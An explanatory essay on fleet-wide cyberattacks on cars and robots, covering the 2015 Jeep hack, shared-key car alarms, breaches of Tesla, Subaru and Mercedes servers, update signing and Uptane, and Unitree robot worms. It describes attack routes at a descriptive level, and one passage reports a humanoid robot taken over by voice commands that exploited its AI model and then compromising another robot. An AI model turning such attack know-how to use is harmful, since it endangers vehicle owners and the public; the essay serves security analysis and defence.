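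*Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) describes how Chris Valasek, of the security company IOActive, and Charlie Miller, of Twitter, remotely attacked an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee. They had compared the designs of many cars and chose the Jeep partly because its entertainment unit connected to both of the car's internal networks, including the one for the engine, brakes and steering.

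The attack relied on two weaknesses. The entertainment unit ran a service that accepted outside commands without checking who sent them, and the barrier between the unit and the control network was too weak to stop an intruder who had broken into the unit.

At first the two could do this only over the car's Wi-Fi, from about 32 metres away. They then found that Sprint, the mobile carrier that connected the cars, did not block traffic between its customers' devices, though they had assumed it would. An attacker with a device on Sprint's network could therefore reach a car from anywhere in the country. Valasek, for example, could contact a Jeep in St. Louis from Pittsburgh.

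The hackers could control more of the Jeep at low speed. They could work the indicators and door locks and falsify the rev counter with the ordinary messages that the car's computers exchange. To stop the engine, disable the brakes or turn the steering wheel, they needed the diagnostic messages that mechanics use for tests, which most of the computers ignore above about 5 to 10 mph. The Jeep was also harder to manipulate than the Prius had been. When its brake computer received contradictory commands, it switched off collision prevention instead of braking.

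The attack was still dangerous despite these limits. Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls* describes a test drive for the magazine Wired in which Valasek and Miller cut the Jeep's transmission and later its brakes, and the car ended up in a ditch. Losing power on a motorway is dangerous at any speed, as owners of the 2025 Jeeps found out. The pair also put little effort into the driving functions because they aimed to show remote access, and they noted that an attacker might get around the limit by forging the car's speed.

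A robotaxi could not have the same protection. The Jeep's steering accepted commands from a computer mainly so that the car could park itself at low speed. An automated driving system has to steer and brake at every speed, so its designers can't make the car ignore such commands on a motorway and have to make sure the commands are genuine instead.

### Counting cars by the repeats

To estimate how many cars were exposed, the pair scanned Sprint's network. In one session they found 2,695 vehicles that seemed to have the flaw, including Rams, Dodges and Chryslers. They did not break into any of them. A car's network address changed whenever it restarted, so the same car could turn up twice. They recognised 21 duplicates by their vehicle identification numbers. The small number of duplicates suggests that many cars were exposed, since a scan of a small population would keep finding the same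 ones.

Ecologists use this idea to count animals. They catch and mark K animals, later catch n, and count the k that already have a mark. One version of the formula is:

Estimated population = (K − 1)(n − 1)/(k − 2)

Valasek and Miller used 2,695 for both K and n, and 21 for k. The result was about 382,000 cars with a standard deviation of about 89,000, for a range of 292,000 to 471,000.

The researchers admitted that their scan did not quite fit the formula, which assumes two separate samples. If the 2,695 were sightings in a single run, they form about 3.6 million pairs, and in 21 of those pairs both sightings were of the same car. One match per 173,000 pairs suggests only about 173,000 cars. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million, and the researchers called their own estimate "a bit low".

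The two figures probably differ partly because they measure different things. The recall covered every vehicle with the vulnerable software, whereas a scan could presumably find only those that were switched on and had a signal. Frequently driven cars would also turn up more often, which lowers the estimate.

The flaw was also wormable, because a compromised car could scan the network for others. The researchers did not build such a worm, and they ended their short passage on it with "Please don't do this. Please." If each compromised car found and compromised another every ten minutes (an invented figure), an attack starting from one car would reach half of 300,000 connected cars in about three hours. An attacker working by hand at one car a minute would need more than three months to do the same.

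### A block in days and USB drives by post

Valasek and Miller told Fiat Chrysler about the exposed service in October 2014 and about the route over the mobile network in May 2015. The company released a software fix on 16 July, and Wired published its article on 21 July. Sprint then blocked the traffic the attack needed. Fiat Chrysler dates the block to 22 July in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), while the researchers date it to 24 July. A US government alert, CISA's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles (FCA) Uconnect Vulnerability* (2015), confirmed the block on 27 July.

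The block took effect within three days of the article, but about two months after the company learned of a problem on the mobile network. It did not change the cars' software, but it cut the number of cars a distant attacker could reach from hundreds of thousands to almost none. By the company's account, an attacker within about 30 metres could still get into the roughly 3% of vehicles whose owners paid for a Wi-Fi hotspot, or about 42,000 of the 1,416,903 vehicles in the recall. According to the official recall summary, reproduced in *Chrysler (fca Us, Llc)*, the block might not have worked on every vehicle.

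Repairing the cars themselves took much longer. Owners could download the fix to a USB drive, wait for one in the post or go to a dealer. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) gives the number of repaired vehicles quarter by quarter, and Tesla's over-the-air correction of October 2021 makes a useful comparison:

| Repair | Time since the fix became available | Share of vehicles repaired |
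| --- | --- | --- |
| Fiat Chrysler, by USB drive or at a dealer | 11 weeks | 38% |
| | 5½ months | 68% |
| | 14½ months | 96% |
| Tesla, over the air | 4 days | over 99% |

The size of Fiat Chrysler's recall does not explain why its repairs were slower. Tesla had only 11,704 cars to repair, but sending software over the air to a million cars takes little more work than sending it to ten thousand. Without Sprint's block, about 880,000 vehicles would still have been open to remote attack at the end of September 2015. Over-the-air updates can also spread faults quickly, as a faulty Jeep update showed ten years later.

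Fiat Chrysler never conceded that the flaw was a safety defect. Its filing put the share of vehicles with the defect at 1%, which is hard to reconcile with all of them having the flawed software. The company also argued that an attack required extensive technical knowledge, a long time to write the code and physical access to a vehicle. This is a fair description of the research, which took Valasek and Miller years. But they needed physical access only to develop the attack. Once it worked, they could have used it on a stranger's Jeep without going near the vehicle.

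### One key for two million alarms

In the summer of 2026, researchers at the University of California San Diego reported a flaw in even more cars. Since 2017, dealers in Southern California have fitted alarms sold as KARR and SWDS, mostly in Hondas, Toyotas, Mazdas, Fords and Jeeps. The alarm sits under the dashboard and takes commands from a phone app over Bluetooth. Every alarm uses the same secret key, so once the researchers had worked it out, they had access to all of them. UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers* reports that the researchers identified at least 1.4 million vulnerable vehicles and, after further analysis, estimated at least 2.2 million.

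An attacker has to be within about five yards of the car. From there they can lock or unlock the doors, sound the horn, flash the lights and stop the car from starting. They cannot stop an engine that is already running.

The flaw was avoidable. In *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems*, Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that three of the six systems of this type they studied were robust. They told the maker of the KARR alarms about the problem on 21 January 2025, and a fix came out a year and a half later, on 20 July 2026.

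Owners have to install the fix themselves through the KARR app. Techlicious explains that carmakers cannot send it through their own update systems because the alarm is another company's product. Many owners have no reason to look for the fix, because dealers also use the alarms to track cars on the lot, and the alarm stays active even if the buyer declines to pay for it. Aaron Schulman, who led the research, says in KPBS's *UCSD researchers discover flaw in KARR anti-theft system* (2026) that about half the people who have one don't know it. Fixing the alarms will probably take longer than Fiat Chrysler's repairs, which took more than a year to reach 96% of the affected vehicles even though the company knew which ones needed a USB drive.

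Acrisure, which sells the KARR system, called the attack highly complex and the real-world risk low, and the researchers have not reported any thefts that used it. The claim about complexity has the same weakness as Fiat Chrysler's defence, because finding the key was hard but an attacker has to do it only once. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity as high in *CVE-2026-18411* (2026).

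### Sharing a flaw and being within reach

The alarms put their flaw in more cars than the Jeep recall covered, yet the worst day they could cause is far milder:

| | Jeep, 2015 | Alarms, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles that share the flaw | 1.4 million recalled | at least 2.2 million |
| Distance from which an attack works | anywhere in the country, on Sprint's network | about five yards |
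| Vehicles one attacker could reach at once | probably hundreds of thousands | a handful |
| Most serious effects | lost drive power; at low speed, lost brakes and false steering | an unlocked car, or a parked car that will not start |
| Fastest way to contain it | one block by the carrier | none; each owner installs a fix |

Jalopnik's *Aftermarket Anti-Theft Device Owners Don't Know How Vulnerable They Are To Hacking* quotes Wired's account of a "mayhem" button that the researchers built into their app, which set off the horns and lights of a group of cars at once. The attack reaches only nearby cars, and a circle with a radius of five yards has room for about half a dozen parked cars. At one car a minute without a break, a thief would need more than four years to get through all 2.2 million, even if they were parked in a single line.

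Radio range limits how many alarms each attacker can reach, but not how many a group can reach together. A gang could spread out over a stadium car park, and a malicious app on many people's phones could in principle reach any alarms those people walked past. Even so, the most likely harm is scattered thefts over several years, which police and insurers are used to. The alarms could raise the average number of incidents considerably while leaving r, the correlation between failures, close to zero, whereas a worm in the Jeeps would have pushed r towards 1.

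Because the alarms have no network connection, they are protected from a distant attacker but hard to repair. The Jeeps were exposed through Sprint's network, but Sprint could also stop the attack there, in a single place.

An attacker can reach many more vehicles through a similar device if it takes commands from a central system. *Affected Vehicle Population in Automotive Cyber Risk Assessments* (Fowler and Maple, 2022) lists a case from 2010 in which a former employee remotely disabled multiple vehicles and sounded their horns. Fowler and Maple knew of no debilitating malware that had spread among vehicles by 2022, but an attacker who gets into a company's server, as a researcher did with Tesla's in 2017, does not need malware that spreads. A shared key can also lead to more damage in machines that can hack each other, as Unitree's robots could.

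### UN Regulation 155 and the missing head count

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) is the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity and the companion to the regulation on software updates. According to *UN R155 compliance*, from the security vendor VicOne, the rule has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026. It does not apply in the United States.

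As with software updates, a maker must first obtain a certificate for its management system. To get it, the maker must show that it has processes to find and treat risks from development until the last vehicle of a type is out of use, to monitor vehicles for attacks, and to deal with serious threats "within a reasonable timeframe". It must then assess the risks of each vehicle type, protect against them and test the protection. The approval authority checks the documents, tests a vehicle of the type, and can refuse approval. The maker must report on attacks and its defences at least once a year.

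An annex lists threats that every maker has to consider. They include unnecessary open internet ports and ways around the separation between a vehicle's networks, which were both weaknesses in the Jeep. The annex also lists stolen signing keys, tampered updates and attacks through the maker's servers. For vehicles that depend on a server, its remedies include recovery measures for an outage, which might have helped in Wuhan.

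The dealer-fitted alarms would largely escape the regulation even in Europe. The Vehicle Certification Agency notes that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under it, and their duty to manage suppliers does not extend to a company that sells alarms to dealers. A carmaker can design its cars to allow for such additions, but it does not control the key inside the alarms.

The regulation covers several routes to a mass attack but doesn't require makers to assess how many vehicles the attack would hit. It defines risk by the harm "to the organization or to an individual", and its list of possible impacts includes unsafe operation and functions that stop working, but not the number of vehicles affected. A maker may still count them, and the fear of a huge recall gives it some reason to. But one maker could assess a break-in at its server as an attack on a single car, while another assesses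 it as an attack on a million.

Most makers use the standard ISO/SAE 21434 to show that they comply, and it has the same gap. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) summarises its method, which works roughly like this:

1. Describe what an attack could do to road users, and rate the harm to safety, finances, operation and privacy on a four-level scale from negligible to severe.
2. Rate how feasible the attack is on another four-level scale, for example from the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment it requires.
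3. Combine the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5.

Distance can affect the second step, because an attack over a network usually counts as more feasible than one that requires physical contact. This makes a remote attack look more likely, but not larger in scale. An easy attack that could kill one driver and an easy attack that could kill drivers in 100,000 cars can both score 5, the top of the scale. Needing more time and expertise lowers an attack's feasibility rating, but the attacker has to put in that time and acquire that expertise only once, however many cars share the flaw.

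For flaws that can kill, counting the affected cars would mostly change nothing, because a maker has to deal with a 5 in any case. The count matters more for attacks that do little to each car. An assessor would reasonably rate an attack that stops one car from moving as moderate, because it causes an inconvenience. If the same attack stopped a thousand cars on a city's main roads, it could keep ambulances from patients, but an assessor who looks at one car at a time would still rate it as moderate.

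Fowler and Maple call the number of affected vehicles an "overlooked aspect" of these ratings and propose a scale for it, based on how many cars of each model are on British roads. An attack would be rated severe if it affected at least one million vehicles, major from 300,000, moderate from 25,000 and negligible below that. They present the scale as an example that other countries would have to adapt.

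Their scale is better than no count, but it measures how many vehicles share a flaw. The alarms would rate as severe even though an attacker can reach only a handful at once, while Waymo's 4,488 cars would rate as negligible, although anyone who took over its server might be able to stop them all. A better measure would be the number of vehicles an attacker could affect before the maker could cut off the attack. That number would be small for the alarms, in the hundreds of thousands for the Jeeps, and the whole fleet for a robotaxi server. Makers would also get credit for arranging in advance for the carrier to block an attack, which Fiat Chrysler apparently had not done.

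Counting the affected vehicles doesn't measure the effect on surrounding traffic. In *A quantitative methodology for systemic impact assessment of cyber threats*, Jayaratne, Lu and colleagues criticise the standard for not looking beyond the vehicle itself and propose adding traffic simulations to the standard's first step. They simulate a hacked car that brakes suddenly and causes a pile-up, remotely disabled cars on the M25 motorway around London, and a roadside transmitter that sends false speed limits and lane closures. For each, they compare the speed and flow of traffic with a normal day and grade the crashes by the severity of the injuries they would cause. The results depend on the assumed traffic, but a regulator could ask for the same calculation with 1, 100 and 10,000 disabled cars to see how many would cause an emergency rather than an inconvenience.

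## Tesla's fleet server in 2017 and later breaches of carmakers' systems

Every car in a fleet accepts commands from the fleet server, so an attacker who controls the server does not need a worm like the one Valasek and Miller warned of. In March 2017, the researcher Jason Hughes gained this kind of access to Tesla's server.

### From charger data to every Tesla

Hughes sold parts from wrecked Teslas and was well known among owners who hacked their own cars. He had already found a flaw that exposed live data on every Tesla charging station in the world, and Tesla had paid him $5,000 for reporting it. He came away with a low opinion of the company's network security, so he kept looking for flaws.

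Electrek's *The Big Tesla Hack* reports that Hughes combined several small flaws to get into a store of software from Tesla's servers. The store included a copy of "Mothership", the server that carries remote commands and diagnostic data between Tesla and its cars. He studied the copy, then probed the real server through his own car's private connection to Tesla. A flaw in Mothership let him pose as any car in the fleet if he had its vehicle identification number, which he could look up in a Tesla database.

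Hughes could then see where any Tesla was and send it commands. The most powerful command was Summon, which moved a car forward or backward a few dozen feet with nobody in it. On a Friday afternoon he emailed his findings to Aaron Sigel, Tesla's head of software security, who phoned within minutes. Hughes asked for the identification number of the Tesla nearest to Sigel and, from his home in North Carolina, moved that car in California. Tesla's staff worked overnight, fixing the main flaw within a few hours and the others within days. The company paid Hughes $50,000, several times its usual maximum reward.

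Most of this account comes from Hughes, who later published an annotated copy of his report. Electrek's editor tested part of it at the time by giving Hughes the number of his own Model S, and Hughes replied with the car's exact location. The size of the payment also suggests Tesla took the flaw very seriously.

Hughes moved one car a short distance, although Electrek's headline says that he gained control over the entire fleet. Nothing in his method limited him to one car, and Tesla had sold roughly 200,000 by then. A program sending 100 commands a second (a rate assumed for illustration) could have sent one to every car in about 33 minutes. Many cars would not have responded, because they lacked Summon, had no signal or were already being driven. The rest would have moved slowly, so the result would probably have been many dents, perhaps some injured pedestrians, and few if any deaths.

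Tesla repaired Mothership within hours, which was fast but still longer than half an hour. It also started the repair after someone phoned to report the problem, whereas in an attack it would have had to work out for itself why its cars were moving. Tesla could presumably have shut Mothership down sooner than it could fix it. A shutdown would have been a minor nuisance for cars with human drivers, but cutting off a driverless fleet could stop it in the road, as apparently happened in Wuhan.

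In July 2017, about four months after Hughes's report, Elon Musk told a meeting of US governors in Rhode Island that a fleet-wide hack was one of Tesla's biggest concerns. He said that someone who hacked all the autonomous Teslas could, as a prank, "send them all to Rhode Island", and that this would be the end of Tesla. He did not mention Hughes. An attacker could do this by changing the cars' destination, without controlling the steering or the brakes, and the cars would probably still drive safely.

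### Three more routes into carmakers' systems

In November 2024 the researchers Sam Curry and Shubham Shah found that Subaru's customer app was well protected, so they looked for a system that the company's employees used. They found a web portal for Starlink, Subaru's connected-car service. A weakness in its password reset let them take over an employee's account, and they easily got past the second login check.

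They could then find almost any connected Subaru in the United States, Canada or Japan with only the owner's surname and postcode, or a number plate. They could lock, unlock, start or stop the car and see everywhere it had been in the past year. *Hacking Subaru* describes how Curry unlocked a friend's car with her permission, and she received no notification. Subaru fixed the flaw 16 hours after the first report. Curry was more troubled by how much an ordinary employee could do with the portal, because "the whole thing relies on trust", and fixing the password reset did not reduce that access.

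*Driving into the Unknown* (2025) describes an attack on Mercedes-Benz. The researchers extracted login details and certificates from parts of a single car, joined the private mobile network that links the cars to the company, and exploited a flaw in a central server. They could then operate door locks, ignition, headlights and windows, which they confirmed on six cars with the owners' consent. The server had about two million accounts in one region. The paper's estimate of about six million cars within reach is the number of connected Mercedes cars worldwide. The researchers warn that makers often run separate servers in different regions, so the same flaws may not have existed everywhere. One of the flaws has an identifier from 2019, so the work was probably several years old when it was published.

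Researchers at the security company Kaspersky audited a carmaker remotely and found a flaw in a contractor's public web application. That flaw, along with weak passwords, gave them access to the carmaker's telematics servers, which exchange data with its cars. From there they could load modified software into a car's telematics unit and reach the internal network that connects the engine and transmission. An attacker could have forced gear shifts or switched off the engine while the car was moving, according to Kaspersky's *Grand theft telematics* (2025).

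This is the most alarming of the four cases and the hardest to check. Kaspersky does not name the maker or give the number of cars or the time to repair, and it sells protection against such attacks. But the route is plausible, since Valasek and Miller also got from a Jeep's entertainment unit to its engine and brakes.

| Case | Way in | Vehicles in reach | Strongest command | Time to repair | Who vouches for it |
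| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla, 2017 | several small server flaws | all connected Teslas, perhaps 200,000 | drive a few dozen feet | hours for the main flaw, days for the rest | Hughes; a journalist tested the location access |
| Subaru, 2024 | password reset in an employee portal | nearly all connected Subarus in three countries | start, stop or unlock | 16 hours | Curry, who tested it on a friend's car |
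| Mercedes-Benz, published 2025 | credentials from one car's parts, then a server flaw | about 2 million accounts, possibly 6 million cars | switch the ignition, unlock | within a month | a peer-reviewed paper, with tests on six cars |
| Unnamed maker, 2025 | a contractor's web application | all of the maker's connected cars | shift gears or stop the engine while driving | not public | Kaspersky alone |

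Tesla, Subaru and Mercedes-Benz made their main repairs on servers, so they did not have to wait for owners to install anything. That was an advantage over the Jeep recall of 2015. But all the repair times in the table are counted from when someone told the company about the flaw. None of the accounts establishes how long the flaw had existed before then or whether anyone else had found it, although Curry says nobody exploited the Subaru flaw maliciously.

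### A dismissed worker and a traffic jam

Hostile attacks on groups of cars are rare in the public record. Two are often cited, and neither gave the attacker control of a moving car.

In early 2010, more than 100 people in Austin, Texas, found that their cars would not start or that their horns kept honking. A dealership had installed devices in the cars so that it could disable them over the internet when customers fell behind on payments. Staff at first suspected a system failure, and the problem stopped only when the dealership reset its passwords, according to The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010). Police charged a 20-year-old whom the dealership had dismissed and said he had used a former colleague's password, Carlton reports in *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* (2010).

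Schneier's *Disabling Cars by Remote Control* quotes Wired's account of how the attack spread. The intruder first looked up particular customers, then found a list of all 1,100 who had the device and began working through it alphabetically. He had disabled about a tenth of the cars he could reach when the dealership stopped him. The device could sound the horn or prevent a car from starting, but apparently could not stop a running engine. People missed work and paid for tow trucks, but nobody seems to have been hurt.

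On 1 September 2022, false orders sent dozens of taxis, all with human drivers, to the same part of Moscow. Yandex, which runs the taxi service, said the drivers had spent about 40 minutes in a traffic jam. The hacker group Anonymous said it had carried out the attack with the IT Army of Ukraine, and Security Affairs reports that a main street was blocked for more than two hours. Both sides had wartime reasons to distort their accounts, but the two times could both be right, since a street can stay blocked after some drivers have left it. The attackers did not break into any car, and it is unclear whether they broke into Yandex's dispatch system or simply placed a lot of orders.

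This was a small-scale version of Musk's prank. It worked even though every taxi had a driver who could see the jam ahead and turn round. A robotaxi will normally go where its server sends it, and a few dozen are enough to cause trouble, as happened with Waymo cars near the Golden Gate Bridge on 4 July 2026. The company would have days to call back cars sent across a continent, but cars sent to a place in their own city could arrive within minutes.

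The small number of hostile cases is somewhat reassuring. Thieves and extortionists have apparently found easier ways to make money than disabling strangers' cars. The small number is weaker evidence about governments or terrorist groups, which might keep such access secret until they wanted to use it.

### What Tesla told the Senate

On 4 February 2026, Senator Andy Kim asked Waymo and Tesla at a hearing whether anyone had ever gained control of their cars. Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, said "the answer is quite simply no", according to the transcript in *Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel* (2026). He said that the controls for going, stopping and steering are in a central layer that "cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle", and that two people must sign any new software with individual keys before a car will accept it.

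Electrek's *Tesla exec tells Congress ‘no one has ever’ taken control* objects that Hughes had done so in 2017. In 2016, researchers at Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, had also gained control of a Model S's brakes from 12 miles away. Tesla fixed that flaw within ten days. Electrek also notes that the researchers in both cases reported their findings, that there is no evidence of a malicious takeover, and that Tesla's security has improved a great deal.

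Moravy was wrong about the past, but he could still be right about how Tesla's current cars work. A person standing behind the car Hughes moved would have been in the same danger whether or not he had reached its driving controls. One could argue that he hadn't, because he sent an official command and the car's own software did the driving.

Jeff Farrah, head of the industry's association, gave the senators a more general defence. He described the vehicles' systems as "a closed universe that the company controls", which keeps some intruders out. Hughes and the Mercedes researchers got into such closed systems with equipment from cars that the maker had sold. A robotaxi company keeps its cars, so outsiders have fewer chances to take one apart. Keeping the cars would not have helped against the weak password reset at Subaru or the contractor's web application.

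In reply to Senator Ed Markey's questions about remote assistance, Aurora said that neither its staff nor outsiders can remotely control the steering, brakes or accelerator of its driverless trucks on the road (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo said that its staff can only advise a car, which can reject the advice, except when they use a tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph. Waymo had never used this tool outside training.

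Tesla's letter to Markey, dated seven weeks after the hearing, describes much wider powers for its remote staff. They can change a robotaxi's destination, reboot its systems, nudge it forward or back and, as a last resort, drive it directly. They can take over only at 2 mph or less and can then go no faster than 10 mph. Direct control has to start from a standstill with a good connection, and staff need a hardware device to log in.

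So someone outside the car can control its driving, though only within limits. If each car enforces those limits, an intruder who takes over the server still can't drive it faster than 10 mph, but if the server enforces them, the intruder could presumably remove them. Tesla writes that the car's automated driving system grants the access, which suggests that the car enforces at least some of the limits.

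Markey had suggested that hostile people might seize an overseas assistance centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles" (quoted in MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators*, 2026). This seems to overstate the risk at Waymo, the only one of the seven companies with assistants overseas, because its assistants respond to one car at a time, and only when the car requests help. But wrong advice can still be dangerous. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation into an incident in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from an assistant and illegally passed a stopped school bus.

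An intruder would probably gain more by attacking the dispatch system than the assistants. A robotaxi server must be able to set destinations, close off areas and call cars back. These ordinary commands are enough to recreate the Moscow jam or stop a fleet in traffic. Making many cars crash at speed is much harder, because it requires either a further flaw inside the cars, like the one Kaspersky reported, or new driving software.

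Tesla regularly changes how its cars drive through over-the-air updates, so anyone who can produce an update that the cars accept can reach the driving controls from outside. The isolation Moravy described is therefore only as good as the protection of the update system, which makes his remark about the two keys the more important half of his answer.

### Why a signing key is worth more than a list of commands

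A fleet server offers a fixed list of commands, so an intruder can do no more harm to each car than the worst command on the list allows. Someone who broke into Subaru's portal could unlock cars but could not steer them, because the portal had no steering command and the intruder could not add one.

A malicious update has no such limit, because it can replace the software that decides which commands a car accepts. It could remove a 10 mph cap, for example. It could also behave normally until a chosen date, so that a staged rollout would not expose it, and then block further updates, including the repair.

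To install a malicious update, an attacker needs both a signature that the cars accept and a way to deliver the update, so control of the update server should not be enough without the signing key. Governments worry about foreign makers partly because a maker lawfully controls both the key and the server.

The protection also depends on the car checking the signature properly, because an attacker who can bypass the check does not have to steal a key. Keen Security Lab bypassed such a check in its second attack on Tesla's cars, in 2017. *Over-the-Air*, its paper on the attack, describes using the weakness to take over the gateway, the computer that separates a car's internal networks. Kaspersky's researchers loaded modified software into a telematics unit, so that unit presumably did not check signatures adequately either.

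Requiring two keys, as Tesla does, makes theft much harder, but only if the keys are kept apart. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 1% chance each year of stealing any given key. If the thefts are independent, the chance of getting both in the same year is 0.01%, or about once in 10,000 years. If one theft in ten also yields the second key, perhaps because both signers use the same office network, the chance rises to 0.1%, or about once in 1,000 years. As in a fleet, a shared weakness makes simultaneous failures more likely, so the second key adds less protection.

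Two honest signers can also approve a release that someone tampered with before it reached them. In 2020, attackers added malicious code to a SolarWinds software product while the company was building it. SolarWinds then signed the update and sent it to thousands of customers. Two-person signing would probably not have caught this unless the signers had independently checked the update, for example by rebuilding it on a separate computer.

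### Uptane: one key online, another out of reach

Uptane is an open standard for vehicle updates, designed on the assumption that attackers will sometimes get into a carmaker's servers. It addresses a conflict between convenience and safety. A server that picks updates for individual cars must sign a new instruction for each request, so its key has to be online, where an intruder can use it. An offline key is much safer, but it is impractical to use thousands of times a day. Older systems had to choose between the two, according to the Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017).

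Uptane divides the work between two collections of files, or repositories:

1. The maker or its supplier signs each new piece of software with offline keys and places it in the image repository. This happens once per release, so people can do it by hand.
2. A car reports what software it has to the director repository.
3. The director chooses what that car should install and signs the instruction automatically with an online key.
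4. The car's main computer checks both signatures, and installs the software only if the director has ordered it and the image repository lists it as genuine.

An intruder who takes over the director can therefore choose only among releases the maker has already approved. The chipmaker Renesas points out that stealing the offline keys generally takes physical access, which rules out most remote attackers.

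| What the attacker controls | Computer that checks both repositories | Small computer that checks only the director |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The director's online key | can withhold a repair or pick an unsuitable genuine release | can install malicious software, given access to the car's internal network |
| A supplier's offline keys | nothing without an order from the director | nothing without an order from the director |
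| Both | can install malicious software on that supplier's parts | can install malicious software |

The design's main weakness is the limited checking shown in the right-hand column. A car contains dozens of computers, and some are too slow or have too little memory for the full set of checks. Uptane allows these computers to check only the director's signature, but its deployment guide recommends full checks wherever possible. These computers also have no fully secure way to stop trusting a stolen key. A carmaker that limits its brake controller to the signature check loses much of Uptane's benefit.

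Uptane also limits the damage a thief can do with stolen keys. Each supplier can hold its own keys, so a thief who steals one supplier's keys cannot sign software for another's parts. A carmaker can also require several keys to sign the same software. The guide recommends letting the director's automated programs add records to the database of cars but not change or delete old ones, which would make it harder for intruders to hide what they had done.

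Offline approval seems to add little work, since each release needs it only once, however many cars receive the update. Even for Tesla's hurried correction of October 2021, calling in a second key-holder would have caused little delay.

It is hard to tell how many cars have this protection. Uptane's *Securing Software Updates for Automobiles*, from around 2018, predicted that more than a third of new cars on US roads would include it within a few years, but the project was forecasting its own adoption. Moravy did not say at the hearing whether Tesla keeps its two keys offline or whether its cars check a second, independent source before installing anything. Regulators could usefully ask every robotaxi company both questions.

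Uptane doesn't cover commands either. It would not have stopped Hughes from using Summon or Curry from unlocking a Subaru, because neither changed any software. A maker could reduce that risk by limiting how many cars one account can command in an hour. In Austin, a limit of five would have revealed the problem after a handful of customers were stranded. A robotaxi company can't put a low limit on the order to pull over, since it may need to pull over all its cars in a city quickly, but it could require a second person to approve any order that goes to more than a few dozen cars. Approval might take a minute or two, which would have made little difference in the San Francisco blackout.

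## Unitree robots: a compromise that can pass from robot to robot

A worm spreads from robot to robot without going through the fleet server, so limits on what the server can command don't stop it. In September 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw that they said would allow such a worm in robots made by Unitree, a Chinese company that sells four-legged and humanoid robots.

### One key in every robot

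To connect a new Unitree robot to Wi-Fi, the owner sends it the network details over Bluetooth. The robots encrypted this exchange, but every robot used the same keys, a flaw shared by the KARR car alarms. The robots also acted on the messages without properly checking their contents. Anyone within Bluetooth range who had the keys could therefore run any program on the robot with full administrative rights.

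The flaw affected the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The security company Recorded Future (2026) also lists the R1. The four-legged and humanoid models had the same flaw because they share firmware, the software built into a device. According to the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025), all Unitree models use firmware that descends from code for the Cheetah, a four-legged research robot from MIT.

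Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who discovered the flaw, called it wormable because "an infected robot can simply scan for other Unitree robots" nearby and compromise them. They inferred this but did not demonstrate it, and the program they released only reboots a single robot. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the flaw as not automatable, perhaps because an attacker has to get close to a robot first. Still, the inference is fairly safe, since a compromised robot has a Bluetooth radio, a computer and the shared keys, which is all a human attacker would need.

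Another team did show a compromise passing between robots that year, using a different flaw. At the GEEKCon hacking contest in Shanghai, the team took over an internet-connected humanoid by speaking to it, exploiting the AI model that interprets its voice commands. OODA Loop reports that the humanoid then used short-range wireless signals to compromise a second robot that had no network connection. Fanatical Futurist (2025) says this took under three minutes and identifies the wireless link as NFC, the technology behind contactless payments. NFC normally works over a few centimetres, so if that is right, the robots must have been almost touching.

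Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025, but the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after they published their findings, Unitree said it had completed "the majority of the fixes" and would send them out soon. GCVE lists Go2 firmware up to version 1.1.8 and G1 firmware up to 1.4.4 as vulnerable, so later versions presumably contain the fix. In the meantime, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and keep their robots on isolated Wi-Fi networks. Makris says he also tried to warn Nottinghamshire Police in England, who were testing a Go2, but got no answer.

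New firmware cannot fix every vulnerability. In December 2025, researchers from the security company Darknavy showed that they could take over a stranger's G1 through the unencrypted radio link to its handheld controller. Unitree replied that it could fix this one only in its next generation of hardware, according to heise's *39C3*. A worm could also block updates, since, as Makris pointed out, an attacker with full control could stop a robot from installing new firmware without the owner noticing.

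### Laflamme's G1 findings of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two more ways to gain full control of a G1, one from the local network and one from within Bluetooth range. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* lists the Bluetooth flaw as affecting only the G1 EDU, a separate model from the standard G1, in firmware up to version 1.5.2.

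By then, each robot had its own key, a clear improvement over one key for all robots. A G1 would give its key to a nearby device only in encrypted form, and only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt it. But the service did this for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking whether they owned the robot, as Paganini explains in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026). Once Laflamme had the key, he used mistakes in the robot's own software to take control of the computer that runs its movements.

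Unitree added the missing ownership check in July, before Laflamme published. When he published, an attacker could still use the rest of the route with an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm that any firmware version fixed either flaw. Version 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, reportedly blocks the Bluetooth attack, but Laflamme has not checked it himself, according to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

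Laflamme tested whether the attack could spread between two G1s in one room. This is better evidence than the 2025 researchers had, but it covers only one step of a worm's spread. Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) says the attack can pass from robot to robot "indefinitely", which extrapolates from that one step.

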